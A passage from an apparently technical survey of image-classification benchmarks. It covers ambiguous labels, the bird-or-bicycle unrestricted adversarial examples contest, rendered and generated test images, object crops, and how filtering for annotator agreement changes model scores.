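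Test designers can also start with clear images, as in contests restricted to unambiguous ones, but this removes only the images that were unclear before the attack. A smaller perturbation limit should reduce the number that the attack makes unclear, but it would also make the test easier. The best network in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* lost 23.1 points of accuracy at 8/255 and 3.4 at 2/255. Its accuracy of 91.74 percent at 2/255 is 24 points above the theoretical ceiling that Zhang and Sun had calculated for that limit.

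## Test sets built so that every image has one right answer

Another way to avoid disputed labels is to choose a task on which people hardly ever disagree. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues chose the task of telling birds from bicycles. They wanted to count a single confident mistake as failure, which is a much stricter standard than accuracy.

### Birds and bicycles

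The team took photographs from OpenImages, a public image collection, and asked several reviewers whether each one contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle. A photograph entered the dataset only if every reviewer answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The instructions defined "definitely" as being confident that no other reviewer would give the opposite answer. The bird or bicycle also had to be real, fill at least half of the photograph and be fully visible. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) gives a bird riding a bicycle and an aerial view of a park as examples of rejected photographs.

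The dataset was meant for a contest between defenders and attackers. A defender submits a classifier that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers receive its code and trained parameters and may submit any picture, including new photographs, composites and computer renderings. At least three reviewers look at the picture. If they all see one class and the classifier names the other, the defence is broken.

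This contest needs no limit on the size of a perturbation, because people judge the final image rather than assume it keeps its earlier label. It would also exclude invalid adversarial images, such as the CIFAR-10 horse that had acquired a dog's features.

A classifier that always abstained would never make a mistake. To enter, a defence therefore had to classify at least 80 percent of a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures, and get all of those answers right. It could abstain on any number of the attackers' pictures. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

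Three reviewers can easily let a doubtful picture through when attackers choose the pictures. If half of all possible reviewers would call a doubtful picture clear, three chosen at random would all do so 12.5 percent of the time. The rules allowed ten submissions a day, so an attacker who sent ten similar pictures would have a probability of $1 - 0.875^{10}$, or about 74 percent, of getting at least one accepted. Noisy ratings made ImageNet-V2 harder than intended in much the same way. The contest organisers let defenders appeal against a picture, and a review board could then ask more people.

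### Why the standard does not suit ImageNet or CIFAR-10

A few wrong labels have little effect on average accuracy. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, a model that always names the object correctly still scores 99 percent. Under the contest's standard, the same model fails at the first clear picture with a wrong label. Allowing the model to abstain doesn't help, because a good model is confident on clear pictures.

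ReImageNet's annotators rejected about 12 percent of the labels in the ImageNet validation set. The organisers' early estimate was much lower, but it still implies about 150 wrong labels. For CIFAR-10, *Hard or Mislabeled?* compared each recorded label with the most common answer for that image in CIFAR-10H and found that the two differed on 0.8 percent of the test images, or about 80.

Reviewers could replace the recorded labels, as in the contest, but they would have to be certain about every class. An ImageNet reviewer would have to rule out 999 other classes, compared with one in bird-or-bicycle, and a third of the validation images show objects from several classes. Requiring all of CIFAR-10H's answers for an image to agree would exclude more than a third of the CIFAR-10 test set. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a model without confident mistakes may be possible only for some unambiguous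 tasks.

### What became of the contest

The organisers first ran a warm-up with fixed attacks, and the contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the results. Each figure is the accuracy at 80 percent coverage, so the model may skip a fifth of the images.

| Model | Submitted | Clean images (%) | Rotations and shifts (%) | Small pixel changes (%) | Boundary attack (%) |
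|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100.0 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The boundary attack starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping the model's answer wrong. The last entry, by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, withstood every attack in the warm-up. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying it and preparing to launch the full contest, which apparently never opened. In October 2024 the software index Ecosyste.ms listed the repository's last update as September 2020, and the front page still has a notice that the contest "will begin".

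The perfect score therefore does not show that the model would have withstood attackers who could submit any image. Brown and colleagues had warned that fixed attacks are easy to beat in uninteresting ways. They stopped both of the warm-up's pixel-changing attacks by adding random noise to the image and rounding the model's output to 0 or 1. This hid the information the attacks needed to find the model's mistakes but did not remove the mistakes.

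The warm-up also lacked the human check on attacked pictures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes training a robust network on the dataset's 30,000 images. It shows bicycle pictures to which a version of the boundary attack had added obvious bird features. The network still classified them as bicycles, and the paper counts this as correct. In the full contest, reviewers would first have decided whether each picture still showed only a bicycle.

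### Rendered images

Two classes are too few for most robustness research. Researchers can cover more classes without disputed labels by building each scene on a computer, so that they know which object it contains. *PUG* (2023) does this with the Unreal Engine, software for making video games. Its ImageNet version has 88,328 images of 724 three-dimensional models, which represent 151 ImageNet classes. The program starts from a standard scene and changes one factor at a time, such as the background, camera angle or light.

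If a classifier recognises an elephant on a road but fails when only the background changes to a museum, the new background caused the error. Photographs rarely allow this comparison because the animal, its pose and the light usually change too. The table shows top-1 accuracy in percent for four of the 11 models tested. The camera column covers turns to the left or right.

| Model | ImageNet | Camera | Size | Background | Texture | Light |
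|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 29.5 | 27.0 | 13.6 |
| ViT-Base, trained on ImageNet-21k | 84.3 | 37.5 | 33.0 | 26.6 | 28.5 | 4.1 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.0 | 52.9 | 42.0 | 40.1 | 19.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 52.3 | 50.6 | 33.0 | 41.1 | 4.3 |

ResNet-50's fall from 81.5 to 38.1 percent combines the effect of turning the camera with the effect of moving from photographs to rendered objects, which look less real. Comparisons between rendered images exclude the second effect if the artificial look affects all of them equally.

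*PUG* reports no significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on its rendered images, whereas ImageNet accuracy closely tracks accuracy on ImageNet-V2. The comparison covers only eleven models, which is too few to detect anything but a strong relationship. Still, individual models differ widely. Swin is slightly less accurate than ViT-Base on ImageNet but 15 points more accurate when the background changes.

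Even when the object in a scene is known, it may be unrecognisable in the image. The very low scores under changed light may partly come from images that are too dark for people as well. Overlapping classes such as "laptop" and "notebook" are also still a problem.

One graphics processor renders an image in about a second, and 64 of them produced a related set of 215,040 animal pictures in about an hour. The main difficulty is finding or buying suitable three-dimensional models, and the ImageNet version covers only about 15 percent of the 1,000 classes.

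### Generated images with a shift of known size

Image generators can produce more realistic pictures. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, use one to make the size of a distribution shift an adjustable setting. Their generator turns a class name and a long list of random numbers into a picture, and the same input always gives the same picture. They draw the training pictures from one region of the possible lists, $S_{\text{train}}$, and the test pictures from another, $S_{\text{shift}}$. The intensity of the shift is the share of the test region that lies outside the training region:

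$$I = 1 - \frac{|S_{\text{train}} \cap S_{\text{shift}}|}{|S_{\text{shift}}|}.$$

In one version, both regions are halves of a sphere, and the researchers rotate the test half by an angle $\theta$. The halves then overlap by a fraction of $1 - \theta/180°$, so a 45-degree rotation gives an intensity of 0.25. The other versions enlarge the test region or allow more extreme random numbers.

The angle is exact, but the intensity is a poor measure of how much the training and test pictures overlap. The program makes each list by taking the midpoint between a random direction and the centre of the half-sphere. Because each list has 3,072 numbers, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the centre, so nearly all midpoints fall in a thin band about 45 degrees from it. After a turn of 20 degrees, the test band is about 48 degrees from the old centre. The half-spheres still overlap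 by 89 percent, but hardly any test pictures come from the band that produced the training pictures. Friedman and Chowers note that their definition works best when pictures are spread evenly over each region. They also measure the shift by the average distance from each test picture to the nearest training picture.

They trained classifiers on sets the size of CIFAR-10, with either CIFAR-10's classes or ten ImageNet classes. All of the classifiers lost accuracy roughly in proportion to the test pictures' distance from the training pictures, even where the pictures still looked much the same to people. Augmentation, a standard technique that randomly alters the training pictures, reduced the drop in accuracy but still left it at around 10 percent.

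Their most useful experiment is a control that the replications of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 lack. A ResNet-20 trained on twice as many pictures from the same region still lost about as much accuracy on the shifted pictures, but one trained on pictures from the generator's whole range lost almost none. Since a network of the same design could classify the shifted pictures after training on similar ones, they were not simply harder or more often mislabelled.

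The method is limited to images the generator can produce. These are 32 by 32 pixels in the CIFAR-10 version and 64 by 64 in the ImageNet version, and the most extreme settings produce visible defects. The labels are the classes that the researchers requested from the generator. A network trained on the whole range could also learn the generator's systematic mistakes, so only people can confirm that the images match their labels.

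Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) had people check a sample of the images in *CNS-Bench*. The dataset applies 14 changes of weather or style, such as snow, at five strengths each. Strong changes sometimes destroyed the object, so they filtered out pictures that no longer showed the requested class. They tested more than 40 classifiers and found that the ranking can change with the strength.

### Crops around one object

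Volkov and colleagues use ReImageNet's boxes to crop real photographs so that each crop contains only one annotated object. They extend each object's box in all four directions until it would touch another box, leaving out any box that already overlaps another. This produces 38,628 "ExCrops" from 96,051 boxes, and the average crop covers 82 percent of its photograph.

| Model | Whole images (%) | ExCrops (%) | Change (points) |
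|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.43 | 77.81 | −13.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.53 | 77.28 | −13.3 |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.00 | 78.87 | −10.1 |
| SigLIP2 | 88.54 | 77.95 | −10.6 |
| DINOv3 | 87.75 | 74.41 | −13.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 75.41 | 65.78 | −9.6 |

Accuracy fell by 9.6 to 13.6 points across the eight models tested, and EVA-02 dropped from first place to third. When a photograph has only one box, the box expands back to the whole picture, so the drop in accuracy must come from photographs with several boxes, where accuracy must have fallen by more than the average.

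In those photographs, a model that could previously name any of the objects must now name a particular one, often smaller, and the crop removes some of the surroundings that would help identify it. Because these changes happen together, the drop in scores does not measure how much the missing labels had inflated the earlier scores. Scores fell more for models that use ImageNet's training labels, perhaps because those models had learned from whole photographs with their usual framing.

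One object can still have two correct labels, such as "cardigan" and "wool". Annotators marked only what a person notices immediately, so a crop may also contain small unlabelled objects.

### What a demand for agreement removes

People disagree about images that have no right answer and about images that have one but are hard to recognise, so a rule that keeps only images people agree on removes images of both kinds. Suppose a test set has 800 clear images, 150 hard ones with a correct label and 50 with no right answer. Models A and B each classify 95 percent of the clear images correctly, but A is right on 50 percent of the hard ones and B on 80 percent. If reviewers must agree unanimously on an image's label for it to stay, the test set keeps all the clear images and 45 of the hard ones.

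| Images scored | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 950 with a right answer | 87.9 | 92.6 | 4.7 |
| The 845 on which reviewers agree | 92.6 | 94.2 | 1.6 |

Both scores rise, and most of B's advantage disappears, because the filter removes the images on which the models differ. Scores rose similarly on the version of ImageNet-V2 made from the images selected most often.

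In ReImageNet, keeping only the images whose new label agrees with the recorded one raises EVA-02's score more than GPT-5.4's. EVA-02 scores 91.5 percent on the 31,448 images with one new label and 96.9 percent on the 28,685 of these where the two labels agree. The filter removes 9 percent of the images but two thirds of EVA-02's errors. It removes only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's errors, so EVA-02's lead grows from 13.7 to 16.0 points. Some of the removed errors are cases where EVA-02 repeated a wrong recorded label, so the filtered score doesn't reflect this weakness.

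Dünkel and colleagues tested two filters on generated pictures that people had labelled as valid or invalid. The first, taken from earlier work, uses CLIP to check whether a picture still matches its class name. It removed 90 percent of the invalid pictures but also 36 percent of the valid ones, and a ResNet-50 then appeared to lose less accuracy under the shift than it did on the pictures that people had accepted. The researchers' own filter compares each picture twice with text and twice with the picture before the change, and rejects it if two of the four comparisons fail. This filter removed 88 percent of the invalid pictures and only 12 percent of the valid ones, and the measured accuracy loss was close to that on the human-checked set.

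Careful human review can recover some doubtful images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests whether classifiers detect objects outside their 1,000 classes. Its annotators reviewed 2,597 validation images that ReImageNet had marked as uncertain or as showing no ImageNet class. If two annotators disagreed about an image, a third joined them, and they excluded it unless all three agreed. The final test set contains 655 of the images, about a quarter. The rest showed an ImageNet class or remained ambiguous.

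Another option is to keep uncertain examples and calculate how uncertain they are. *Generating the Ground Truth* (de Vries and Thierens, 2023) does this for tabular data by fixing a rule that determines every label, then hiding some of the columns the rule uses.

Researchers who instead keep only the images that models get wrong end up collecting wrong labels. Of the ImageNet images that all 66 supervised classifiers in *Hard or Mislabeled?* got wrong, 26 percent were correctly labelled but showed several labelled objects. Only 11 percent, or 204 images, had a correct label and showed a single kind of object. If other photographs are similar, finding 10,000 such images would require about 2.5 million candidates, though a less extreme definition of "hard" would reduce that number.
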